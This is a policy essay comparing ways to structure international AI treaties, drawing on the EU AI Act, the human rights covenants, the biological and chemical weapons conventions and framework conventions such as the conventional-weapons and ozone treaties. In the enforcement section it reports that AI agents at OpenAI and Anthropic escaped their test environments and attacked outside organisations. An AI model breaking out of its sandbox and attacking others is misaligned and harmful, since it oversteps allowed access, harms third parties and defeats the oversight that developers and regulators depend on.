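Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

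A voluntary code of practice details one way to comply with the Act, and companies that don't sign it must show that they comply in another way. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but Meta still had not signed in May 2026, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The code's deadline for a first incident report is two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for a breach of fundamental rights.

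Signatories also promise to continue developing or releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest the EU comes to a general capability prohibition, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Act itself would let a developer train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP. If the model proved dangerous, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises models, could order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, but any downloaded copies would stay in circulation.

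### What the two parts share

Both parts rest on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. For police use of biometrics, the original Act also relied on the EU's power over data protection. The two parts don't bind exactly the same states, because Denmark has an opt-out from EU rules on policing. It has to apply the rules on models but not the limits on police face recognition.

Some of the EU AI Act's definitions cover both rights violations and threats to safety. "Systemic risk" includes harm to fundamental rights as well as to public health and security, so a provider has to consider whether its model could enable large-scale discrimination or help someone make a weapon. A "serious incident" can be a death, a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

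One law also makes it easier to share evidence. The AI Office may use what it learns from inspecting AI systems only to enforce the Act, but since the Act contains both sets of rules, the evidence can be used to enforce either. By contrast, according to the omnibus's preamble, officials need the company's consent to use evidence gathered under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to enforce the AI Act. Two separate AI treaties could create the same obstacle unless their drafters expressly let inspectors share evidence.

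The parts differ in most other respects:

| | Banned practices | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | February 2025; December 2026 for the two new bans | August 2025 |
| Enforcer | National authorities; AI Office for some systems; European Data Protection Supervisor for EU bodies | AI Office |
| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
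| Main evidence | A system's purpose, its effect on people, police approvals | Compute records, test results, incident reports |
| Method of change | New legislation | The Commission can change the FLOP threshold unless Parliament or the member states object |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine for a banned practice at 7% of turnover. The maximum for failing to take required precautions against catastrophic risks is 3%, which Christoph estimates would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet; 7% would exceed €21 billion. A company could therefore be fined more for reading its workers' emotions than for failing to check whether its model could help build a weapon. The difference is understandable because the Act bans the first outright and only requires precautions against the second. A treaty that prohibited dangerous training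 runs would need to fine them more heavily than banned uses. The largest fines may also miss the most likely offenders, public authorities, because each member state decides whether regulators can fine its own.

The two methods of change are worth copying, since compute thresholds become outdated faster than use bans. Changing the bans takes longer, but it isn't always slow. The EU adopted the two bans on sexual material in July, about eight months after the European Commission proposed the omnibus. In the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, most of the member states consulted had seen no need to amend the list. One suggested considering a ban on AI intended to develop or spread malware, but the Commission thought other EU laws seemed to cover that danger and left the idea for further monitoring.

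### Enforcement by the end of 2026

The AI Office's powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through a remote connection or its source code, and order corrective measures. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The office may lack the staff to follow them up. Christoph describes the unit for these models as small and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

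Enforcement of the bans has been slower. The Future of Privacy Forum dates its start to August 2025 and the Commission to August 2026. Many governments weren't ready by the earlier date, when they were supposed to have named their authorities. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points still covered only eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

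The omnibus moved some of this work to the AI Office. With some exceptions, the office alone now enforces the bans against companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models, and against systems that form part of very large online platforms. If a company's chatbot manipulated its users, the office would investigate both the chatbot and the risk assessment for the model behind it. The office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms to investigate an AI system such as the chatbot, but the powers over models that Christoph describes don't include entering a building. National authorities still supervise police camera networks.

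The AI Office does not appear to have opened a formal case under Article 5 by early December 2026. In January the Commission opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material from its Grok tool appeared on the platform. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission used the Digital Services Act. The AI Act had no specific ban on such images at the time.

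The rules on models have produced a more advanced case. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments. OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's attacked three organisations. The AI Office decided that the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient and demanded more, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, although the Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

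### Exclusions for security and research

The Act doesn't cover supplying or using AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. As in the Council of Europe convention, the exclusion extends to private contractors. An intelligence service could use an AI system to rank citizens by loyalty without breaching Article 5, as long as the system served only national security.

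The Act excludes systems and models that serve only scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a system or model on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model likewise leaves out models used for research before their release. Like the convention's research exclusion, these provisions could exempt a dangerous model for as long as its developer kept it in the laboratory.

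The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents will test how far the exclusion for testing extends, because both happened during tests. Stanciuc's report, which relies on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, suggests that the Commission could treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act extends that far. The Act does cover "testing in real world conditions", but defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that breaks out of a laboratory test and attacks another company doesn't obviously fit that definition. If the Commission loses this argument, the Act's incident reports and evaluations will cover little of what happens before release.

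### What would carry over to a treaty

The EU will use the Act to apply the Council of Europe's AI convention to private actors. The convention could take effect in April 2027, but the Act's high-risk rules, which contain many of the detailed safeguards for people affected by AI, start in December 2027 at the earliest. Other EU laws would have to apply the convention in the meantime, which the EU's declaration in the Dutch Treaty Database allows.

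A treaty could also copy the Act's structure, with shared definitions and incident reports but separate enforcers, penalties and amendment procedures. The omnibus is encouraging evidence that this structure can survive a renegotiation. It postponed the high-risk rules and added two bans, but did not change the start date for the AI Office's powers over models.

The politics behind the Act would be harder to copy in a treaty. The EU passes laws like this one with the approval of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, usually at least 15 of the 27 member states representing at least 65% of the population. A government that objected to the limits on its police could be outvoted and still have to apply them, whereas it could refuse to join a treaty.

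Every EU member state is also subject to the Court of Justice. If a government fails to appoint an authority or lets its police ignore Article 5, the Commission can sue it there, and the court can impose financial penalties. Companies can challenge their fines in the same court. By contrast, the International Court of Justice can usually hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it for disputes in general.

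Companies outside Europe obey the Act because they want European customers. The AI Office can remove a model from a market of about 450 million people, and few developers would give up that market to avoid an evaluation. Market access has much less influence over a company that trains a model only for its own use, or over a foreign police force that builds its own cameras. A treaty would need to withhold a different benefit, such as AI chips.

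States negotiating a new treaty could choose to cover their intelligence services, which the EU's legislature could not do in the AI Act. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, so support from most governments would not have been enough.

The Act also required less of EU members than a combined treaty would require of its parties. European governments accepted limits on their own police, with some exceptions. But by Schwab and colleagues' count, the EU hosts no frontier developer, so the duties on the most capable models fall mainly on American and Chinese companies. A treaty with a training limit would require the United States and China to stop their own companies from building the models they most want.

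## Treaties that negotiators divided in two

Governments have twice split a single subject into two treaties because its parts seemed to need different enforcement. In the 1950s they divided human rights between two covenants. In the early 1970s they banned biological weapons and left chemical weapons for a later treaty.

### The human rights covenants

After the UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, its Commission on Human Rights began turning it into a binding covenant. The first draft contained only civil rights, such as freedom from arbitrary arrest. In December 1950 the General Assembly told the commission to add economic, social and cultural rights, such as the rights to work and education. On 5 February 1952 the Assembly narrowly reversed that decision and asked for two covenants.

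The arguments appear in the United Nations' *Annotations on the text of the draft International Covenants on Human Rights* (1955). Supporters of two covenants said courts could enforce civil rights but perhaps not social ones. A government could stop arbitrary arrests immediately but might need years and a great deal of money to provide schools for everyone. These supporters therefore wanted a committee to help settle complaints about civil rights, and periodic reports on social rights. An American delegate had told a United Nations meeting in 1951 that social rights were objectives rather than rights a court could uphold.

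Their opponents replied that this was the wrong way to divide the rights. Courts in some countries could already enforce certain social rights, while in other countries civil rights were still a distant goal. One suggestion was a single covenant that each state would join with a declaration of which rights it would treat as enforceable law and which as a programme to carry out over time. Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, states now make a similar declaration about how they will address private companies.

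The dispute was mostly about supervision. According to the United Nations annotations, the number of covenants would hardly have mattered without any enforcement measures. *Some Rights Are More Equal than Others*, a history of the period, likewise finds that states in the late 1940s disagreed more bitterly about enforcement than about social rights.

The United States was also concerned about ratification, since its Senate was unlikely to accept a treaty containing social rights. The United Nations' *General Assembly 6th session 3rd Committee 360th meeting* (1951) records a proposal for two equally important covenants, open for signature at the same time, on the ground that any other procedure would delay ratification by some governments. The Assembly adopted this plan and asked for the two covenants to contain as many similar provisions as possible. An international trade union federation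 told a United Nations meeting in 1952 that it would have preferred one document, but accepted two on the understanding that states would ratify both together.

States could ratify either covenant without the other. The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992 but has never ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. China has ratified only the second, in 2001. Both countries might have stayed out of a single covenant, so the split probably brought each of them under some binding rules, but it also let each leave out the half it found harder to accept.

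After deciding to have two covenants, the Assembly still took almost 15 years to adopt them, on 16 December 1966, and both took effect in 1976. But the split let the drafters set different duties for each kind of right. Governments must "respect and ensure" civil rights, while they need only take steps towards the full realisation of social rights, as far as their resources allow.

Supervision of the two covenants was unequal for decades. The civil covenant had its own expert committee from the start, and an optional procedure for individual complaints took effect with the covenant in 1976. Government delegates reviewed the reports on social rights until an expert committee took over in 1987. Individuals could not complain under the social covenant until 2013.

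Critics warned in 1951 that two covenants would create a hierarchy of rights, and some lawyers did later argue that social rights were hardly legal rights at all. Whelan and Donnelly (2007), in *The West, Economic and Social Rights, and the Global Human Rights Regime*, argue that Western governments strongly and consistently supported social rights when they built the post-war order, although many people blame Western hostility for the lower standing of these rights. *US History on Economic, Social, and Cultural Rights* (2014) cites evidence of official American opposition to the social covenant between 1980 and 2009. The two findings are compatible because they mostly concern different periods.

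A single covenant might still have given social rights lower standing. The commission's combined draft of 1951 already set out governments' duties on social rights in a separate clause. The 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child covers both kinds of rights under one committee, but it also makes social rights depend on a country's resources. Even so, a single committee might have given social rights more attention in the 1970s and 1980s than government delegates did.

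### Biological and chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states make and store them. Britain proposed a new treaty on biological weapons alone in a working paper of 6 August 1968, listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. Britain's draft convention of July 1969 would have banned production and possession as well as use, according to Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare*.

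Biological weapons were easier to ban because armies had little use for weapons that act slowly and can infect their own side. Militaries had stockpiles of chemical weapons, and the United States was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Wright, in a history of biological warfare policy, describes a 1969 UN resolution that implicitly censured this use. Only the United States, Australia and Portugal voted against it. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had wanted officials to stop using the abbreviation "CBW" because it lumped two separate programmes together, according to the US State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

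The Soviet Union and its allies at first insisted on one treaty for chemical and biological weapons. SIPRI's *The Prevention of CBW* (1971), written during the negotiations, set out the objections to splitting the treaty. People had long regarded both as covered by a single taboo, and soldiers might conclude that a treaty banning one condoned the other. A separate treaty on biological weapons might also be "cosmetic", since the United States had already given them up. But SIPRI thought such a treaty could persuade states with secret stocks to abolish them and could prevent the development of weapons that nobody could yet foresee.

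Without a separate treaty on biological weapons, there would probably have been no treaty. SIPRI reports that in August 1970 the American delegate in Geneva admitted that his government didn't know what adequate verification of a chemical ban would be. Hansard's *Treaty on Chemical and Biological Warfare* records a minister telling Parliament that the Soviet Union agreed on 30 March 1971 to negotiate on the basis Britain had proposed. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972, less than four years after the British paper, and took effect on 26 March 1975. Its parties promised to continue negotiating on chemical weapons in good faith, but set no deadline.

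The convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto. SIPRI had judged the need for formal verification "relatively slight", partly because states don't usually make agreements they intend to break.

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention while serving as one of its three depositaries, expanding a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. If the convention had provided for inspections, inspectors might have missed some of the work, because several of the factories could also make civilian products, but they would have had a right to ask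 about Sverdlovsk.

In September 1994 the convention's parties agreed to negotiate ways to strengthen it, as Dando and Whitby recount in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (2025). The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. In 2006 the parties settled for a small support unit that has no power to conduct inspections. The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018) mentions the unit among the convention's later additions.

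The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993, almost 21 years after the Biological Weapons Convention, and took effect on 29 April 1997. The longer negotiation produced much stronger rules and a permanent inspectorate, the OPCW. By July 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile.

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, while governments were still negotiating a chemical weapons convention. An earlier convention might not have stopped Iraq, since it was already violating the Geneva Protocol. But controls on trade in the ingredients could have made the weapons harder to produce.

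### Which half of an AI package is which

| | Human rights | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Texts opened for signature | Both in 1966 | 1972 and 1993 |
| Treaties in force | Both in 1976 | 1975 and 1997 |
| Half with weaker supervision | Social rights | Biological weapons |
| Closest match for a use ban | Civil rights | Biological weapons |
| Closest match for a training limit | Social rights, loosely | Chemical weapons |

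A ban on social scoring resembles a civil right, because a government can obey it immediately and a court can order a violation to stop. A training limit resembles the rights in the 1966 covenant on economic and social rights only in needing regular expert review. Unlike those rights, it can't be phased in, because one prohibited training run might do irreversible harm. The rights best suited to courts got the stronger supervision in 1966, but the AI rules best suited to courts are the ones that the United States and China seem least willing to accept internationally, so use bans could become the neglected half even though they are easier to write into law.

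A limit on AI training resembles the chemical weapons ban because inspectors can look for large sites and count what is there. A surveillance ban resembles the biological weapons ban because the equipment can be small and has many lawful uses. The comparison fits the dangers less well, since a pathogen can spread beyond anyone's control, as an escaped AI model might, but a camera network can't. Both weapons bans also restrained the same armies, whereas the two AI prohibitions would mainly restrain different people.

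If governments followed the order of the 1970s, they would agree on use bans first, probably with weak verification, and promise a limit on training compute later. A long wait would do more damage than it did with chemical weapons, because the limit could be out of date before governments adopted it.

Agreeing on the training limit first would avoid that delay, but SIPRI's objection would then apply to surveillance. Governments might claim the treaty had deliberately left it unrestricted. The objection is weaker here than it was in 1971, because there is no binding worldwide ban on AI surveillance for a narrower treaty to undermine. The drafters could promise later talks on use bans and set a date for them, but they could not make governments agree by that date.

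### One institution or many

Researchers have also debated whether to centralise AI governance as a whole. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to compare a single umbrella body with a collection of separate institutions. They treated centralisation as a matter of degree.

A single secretariat can prevent rules from conflicting. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly three decades to agree on a correction. Separate AI treaties could conflict in the same way if one required data centres to keep detailed records for chip inspectors and the other required them to delete personal data quickly. A single secretariat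 would be more likely to notice the conflict before governments signed. It would also save poorer states and civil-society groups the cost of attending several sets of meetings.

One argument against centralisation is that it slows negotiations. Cihon and colleagues point out that 19 countries needed eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while 125 parties to the Uruguay Round needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. They expect talks on a new technology to be especially slow when a few states have much more at stake, or know much more, than the rest. Both are true of AI. Splitting a treaty may help less than expected, however. When negotiators divided the human rights covenant in two, the same governments still had to agree on both texts.

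With a single institution, lobbyists have only one body to capture, and a public failure could discredit later attempts. But powerful governments and companies can also dominate a patchwork of separate institutions, because they can afford to send people to every meeting.

Fragmentation also allows forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever institution suits it. Developed countries moved negotiations on intellectual property rules from a UN trade and development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization, despite protests from developing countries. Campaigners against landmines used the same tactic when they left a slow forum for new talks and got a ban. With separate AI treaties, a government could keep negotiations on surveillance in a forum that only issues recommendations. A combined treaty would make that harder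 for its parties, but a government could still refuse to join.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be beneficial if it covered "a set of coherent issues", but that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. One of their examples, a body that governs computing hardware, fits a treaty on training limits better than one that also covers social scoring, because training limits and social scoring bans need little of the same evidence.

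The patchwork of institutions has grown since 2020. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes a survey that found more than a hundred institutions, concentrated in Europe, whose functions differ only slightly. It also draws on research into how dissatisfied states create rival institutions to contest existing rules. Separate treaties for use bans and training limits would at least divide the work by subject, whereas rival blocs might each create a body to cover both.

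Several later writers accept or prefer a patchwork. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that networks of governments, companies and civil society may suit a fast-changing technology better than a single point of control, and cites Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage water and fisheries. That analogy supports experimenting with use bans more than with training limits, because a use ban can do some good in one country, while a developer could avoid a strict training limit by moving to the country with the loosest one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists such relocation among the problems that are harder to address without strong international coordination, but it also lists lost sovereignty and long negotiations among the drawbacks of coordinating.

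*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) goes further and disputes that advanced AI is one subject. It separates ordinary governance, where many institutions overlap, from strategic competition, where it finds no meaningful international regime. It attributes this absence to states' lack of shared norms, openness and means of verification. On that view, a single treaty would tie workable rules to a subject on which states are not ready to cooperate. Verification is less of an obstacle than the paper suggests, since inspectors could already start counting chips at known data centres.

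Maas, one of the three researchers behind the 2020 comparison, returned to the subject in a 2025 book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*. The review essay *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) praises the book for not seeking a single institutional blueprint, but objects that its frequent "we" hides the differences between states, international institutions and technology companies. The same objection applies to any plan for dividing an AI treaty, because the governments choosing which half to negotiate first would include those with the most to lose from each half.

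## A framework convention with optional protocols

A framework convention with optional protocols is a compromise between a single treaty and two separate ones. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, is the closest existing model for an AI treaty of this kind. In November 2026, its parties tried and failed to open negotiations on a protocol about autonomous weapons.

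### From framework to binding protocol

The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) puts all its bans in protocols, not in the main text. Any state may join if it accepts at least two protocols, and it can accept others later. Each protocol takes effect separately, six months after 20 states have accepted it.

A party that wants a new protocol sends its proposal to the UN Secretary-General, who asks the other parties whether to hold a conference. If a majority agrees, and it includes at least 18 parties, the Secretary-General must call one and invite every state, even those outside the convention. The conference can adopt the protocol, but no state has to accept it.

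The convention began with three protocols and now has five, one of which exists in two versions. The UN disarmament office's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025) gives the number of parties to each.

| Protocol | Subject | In force since | Parties, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Weapons whose fragments X-rays can't detect | 1983 | 121 |
| II | Mines and booby traps | 1983 | 96 |
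| II, amended | Stricter rules on the same weapons | 1998 | 107 |
| III | Incendiary weapons | 1983 | 117 |
| IV | Blinding lasers | 1998 | 111 |
| V | Explosive remnants of war | 2006 | 99 |

The convention has 128 parties, and three-quarters of them have accepted even the least popular text. But some countries accepted protocols late or not at all. United Nations treaty records show that the United States joined the convention in 1995 but accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons only in 2009. France took 14 years to accept the same protocol, and Israel still hasn't. The United States also reserved the right to use incendiary weapons in some air attacks near civilians, if commanders expect other weapons to do more harm.

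The two-protocol minimum applies only when a state joins. A party can later leave a single protocol on one year's notice, and the text does not require it to keep two.

Amendments also bind only the states that accept them. In 2001 the parties extended the convention to civil wars, and 90 of the 128 have accepted the change. Partial acceptance of a landmine rule still protects some people. But if a limit on AI training had the same uptake, developers could avoid it by building data centres in the 38 states that had not accepted it.

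The convention has no inspectors. West Germany proposed a committee of experts to check alleged violations, but the 1980 conference could not agree on it, and France and Italy recorded their regret. When China signed, it complained that the lack of verification weakened the convention's binding force.

### The November 2026 review conference

Since 2023 a group of government experts had been working on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the parties' report of their annual meeting (United Nations (2025)). The group adopted its findings by consensus on 4 September 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed that the review conference in Geneva start negotiations on binding rules. Halfway through the week, a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*,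 suggested that a large majority agreed.

However, the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. On Friday afternoon the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled delegates because the convention was already a framework. By about two in the morning the plan was to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions, and by half past three both had been removed.

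The parties finally agreed to spend two years "elaborating" an instrument, again by consensus, without settling whether it will be binding. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the work should establish which weapons existing law forbids and which ones governments could regulate. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though she accepted that others might view it less favorably. The new mandate goes slightly further than the one from 2023, which covered only elements of an instrument. But Russia or the United States can still stop the instrument from becoming law.

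The parties have chosen to work by consensus, but the treaty's text doesn't plainly require it. The text lets a majority call a conference and provides only that the conference "may agree" on a protocol. The drafters of an AI convention could avoid the problem by including a voting rule, since a government that loses a vote on a protocol can still decline to join it.

Governments can also negotiate a separate treaty when a framework is blocked. In 2008 a group of them banned cluster munitions this way, and their treaty now has more than 110 parties. The parties to the conventional-weapons framework kept working on a milder protocol. A draft (United Nations, 2010) would have exempted some cluster munitions and let states put off compliance for up to 12 years, but the parties never adopted it. The separate treaty is much stricter, but the United States, Russia and China have stayed out of it.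 Supporters of a ban on social scoring might accept a stricter treaty without those countries, but their absence would defeat the purpose of a limit on AI training.

### Ozone, tobacco and tax

The most successful framework convention protects the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to little more than research and cooperation. Thirty months later they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. It took effect in January 1989. Both treaties now have 198 parties, and governments have phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals the protocol controls.

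The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 states or regional organisations, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. Parties also had to stop importing those chemicals from countries that stayed outside. From 1990 a fund paid poorer countries' extra costs of complying.

The Montreal Protocol's rule on changes matters most for AI. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most developing parties can tighten the limit on a chemical already covered. The new limit binds all parties, including those that voted against it. By 1992 the parties had turned a plan to halve CFCs into one that ended nearly all production in rich countries by 1996.

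The World Health Organization's tobacco convention followed a slower path. Governments adopted it in 2003, and it has 183 parties. Its first protocol, against smuggling, followed in 2012 and took six more years to collect 40 ratifications. About 70 states have joined the protocol, fewer than four in ten of the convention's parties. It obliges governments to license manufacturers and track cigarette packets through the supply chain, which costs money and requires a competent customs service. The convention is still useful without the protocol because its own articles cover advertising, health warnings and smoke-free places.

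Governments negotiating the UN tax convention are trying to avoid the long gap between framework and protocol. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 119 to 9, with 43 abstentions, to negotiate a framework and two protocols at the same time. One protocol covers taxes on cross-border services and the other covers tax disputes. States that join the framework can choose whether to join each protocol. All three texts are due in 2027. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, so the finished agreements may not include the home country of many of the largest multinational companies.

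### Why some frameworks stay empty

These treaties all have the same basic form, so the form can't explain the differences between them. The ozone parties had a measurable quantity to reduce and could agree to reduce it further without starting a new treaty. They also put countries that stayed outside at a disadvantage. By contrast, countries outside the tobacco protocol can benefit from other countries' customs work without joining, and the conventional-weapons parties gave every member a veto.

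But the ozone negotiators had advantages that no drafter can create. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and some expected to profit from the substitutes. A developer that gives up a large training run has no substitute to sell. Frontier AI also has few producers, though, and governments can count and withhold the specialised chips they use.

The tobacco convention suggests a modest safeguard, which is to put useful duties in the framework itself so that it is worth having even if nobody joins a protocol. An AI framework with only principles and an annual conference would lack this safeguard.

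### Could the Council of Europe convention be the framework?

One AI framework convention, the Council of Europe's, already exists but is not yet in force. Its preamble allows for further instruments to deal with "specific issues relating to the activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems. An early draft mentioned such instruments only for the use of AI "in specific sectors", such as health care or policing. The final wording also covers training, since model building is part of the life cycle. Elsewhere, the preamble encourages governments to consider wider risks, including those to human health and the environment.

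Article 23 lets the parties consult on possible supplements and amendments, but not adopt them on their own. The Council's Committee of Ministers would have to approve an amendment, and every party would then have to accept it. A protocol would bind only the states that ratified it, so it is the more realistic route for anything controversial.

A rights protocol would fit the convention well, because parties must already assess the need for bans on certain uses. A group of them could put the bans they had decided on into the protocol. European Union members could start from the AI Act, so they would have to change little.

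A protocol on frontier AI would fit the convention badly, because the Council of Europe's explanatory report confines the convention to the organisation's mandate. Drafters could give the protocol its own scope so that it covered unreleased systems, which the convention excludes. But they could not remove the defence exclusion in the Council's statute, so the protocol could not restrict what armed forces train. China also has no obvious reason to seek a European human-rights organisation's approval to limit its own companies.

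### Proposals for a new framework

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada, proposes a convention that would set common aims and institutions and leave specific commitments to protocols. Governments could then address an urgent risk before they had agreed on everything else. The convention's breadth appeals to states that want a share of AI's benefits as well as protection from its dangers. But Villalobos and Maas warned about such breadth in their study of the framework model. Their remedy, a list of intended protocols with dates, would suit the CIGI proposal.

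The proposal does not specify what the first prohibitions should say, which is the harder part of the work. Guterres's November 2026 request for a multilateral framework within a year does not specify this either. A framework without at least one drafted protocol could be adopted quickly and then go a decade without one, as the tobacco convention did.

### A sample architecture

The design below is illustrative. It borrows from the treaties above and from the provisions discussed in earlier sections.

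| | Framework | Rights protocol | Frontier protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers; fund a small secretariat | No social scoring or mass surveillance | No training above the compute limit; register large chip clusters |
| Who may join | Any state | Any party to the framework | Any state, even outside the framework |
| Takes effect after | 20 ratifications | 10 ratifications | 20 ratifications, including the United States and China |
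| Verification | Public reports | National auditors, visits by international experts, individual complaints | Chip registers, on-site inspectors, satellites |
| Changing the rules | Amendment binds states that accept it | Amendment binds states that accept it | Limit falls yearly unless parties vote to keep it; binds all |
| Exit | 12 months' notice, after leaving the rights protocol | 12 months' notice | Four months' notice, only for extraordinary events |

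The framework covers incident reports and whistleblowers because those measures help with both kinds of prohibition. Everything else belongs to one of the two protocols, each of which has its own supervisory body.

The frontier protocol names the United States and China as states that must join before it takes effect, because requiring a share of computing power instead would work poorly. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about 75% of the capacity of the large AI clusters they tracked, and China about 15%. On those figures, the United States could meet the ozone treaty's two-thirds test alone, and with a few allies it could meet an 80% test without China. Naming the two states lets either one stop the protocol from taking effect, but the limit would achieve little anyway if either stayed out.

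The rule for changing the limit reverses the default in the MIRI draft, so the limit falls automatically unless the parties agree to stop it. If it fell by two-thirds each year, to match a threefold annual gain in efficiency, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be about 1.2 × 10²² after four years. A government that thought this too strict would have to persuade the others, which gives the United States and China a strong reason to resist the clause. They might accept a slower rate.

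The exit rules also need to keep a state that leaves the framework in the frontier protocol until it leaves that separately. Under the conventional-weapons treaty, a party that leaves the framework leaves every protocol too. The same rule in an AI treaty would let a government leave the frontier protocol without claiming extraordinary events. Drafters could also adapt the weapons treaty's rule that a party at war remains bound until the war ends. For AI, a party would remain bound until inspectors had finished any investigation already under way.

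### If states join only the easy protocol

Which protocol is easier to accept depends on the state. Kenya trains no frontier models, so the frontier protocol would require little of it apart from inspections, and might bring easier access to chips. An EU member already bans social scoring and could accept most of the rights protocol with few domestic changes. A government with a large camera network and no frontier developer would join the frontier protocol but not the rights protocol.

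The conventional-weapons treaty requires each party to accept at least two protocols. That rule wouldn't work here if there were only two protocols, because every party would have to accept both, and the framework would become a package again. Parties would begin to have a real choice once there were four or five, for example if they split social scoring from surveillance and added protocols on hacking agents and biological weapons. Governments would then probably pick the two that required the least of them, much as most parties to the weapons treaty accepted the ban on undetectable fragments.

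The International Labour Organization uses a milder device. Its members must report, when asked, on labour conventions they haven't ratified and explain what prevents ratification. An AI framework could require the same. A government that refused the surveillance ban would then have to defend its refusal in public every few years, which would give campaigners an occasion to press it. The American and French delays over incendiary weapons show that a refusal needn't be final, but a similar delay would leave people under surveillance for 14 years.

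The rights protocol would probably have few members at first, mostly states that already limit their own use of the practices it bans. A separate treaty would do no better, and under the framework convention the states would share a secretariat.

### If the main computing states stay out

No arrangement of protocols can make the United States or China want a training limit. If either refused, the frontier protocol would not take effect, but the framework and the rights protocol would continue without it.

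The design does remove one excuse for staying out of the frontier protocol, because the United States and China could join it without joining the framework or its rights institutions. The Convention on the Rights of the Child is a precedent. The United States has never ratified that convention, but in 2002 it ratified two of its optional protocols, on child soldiers and on the sale of children.

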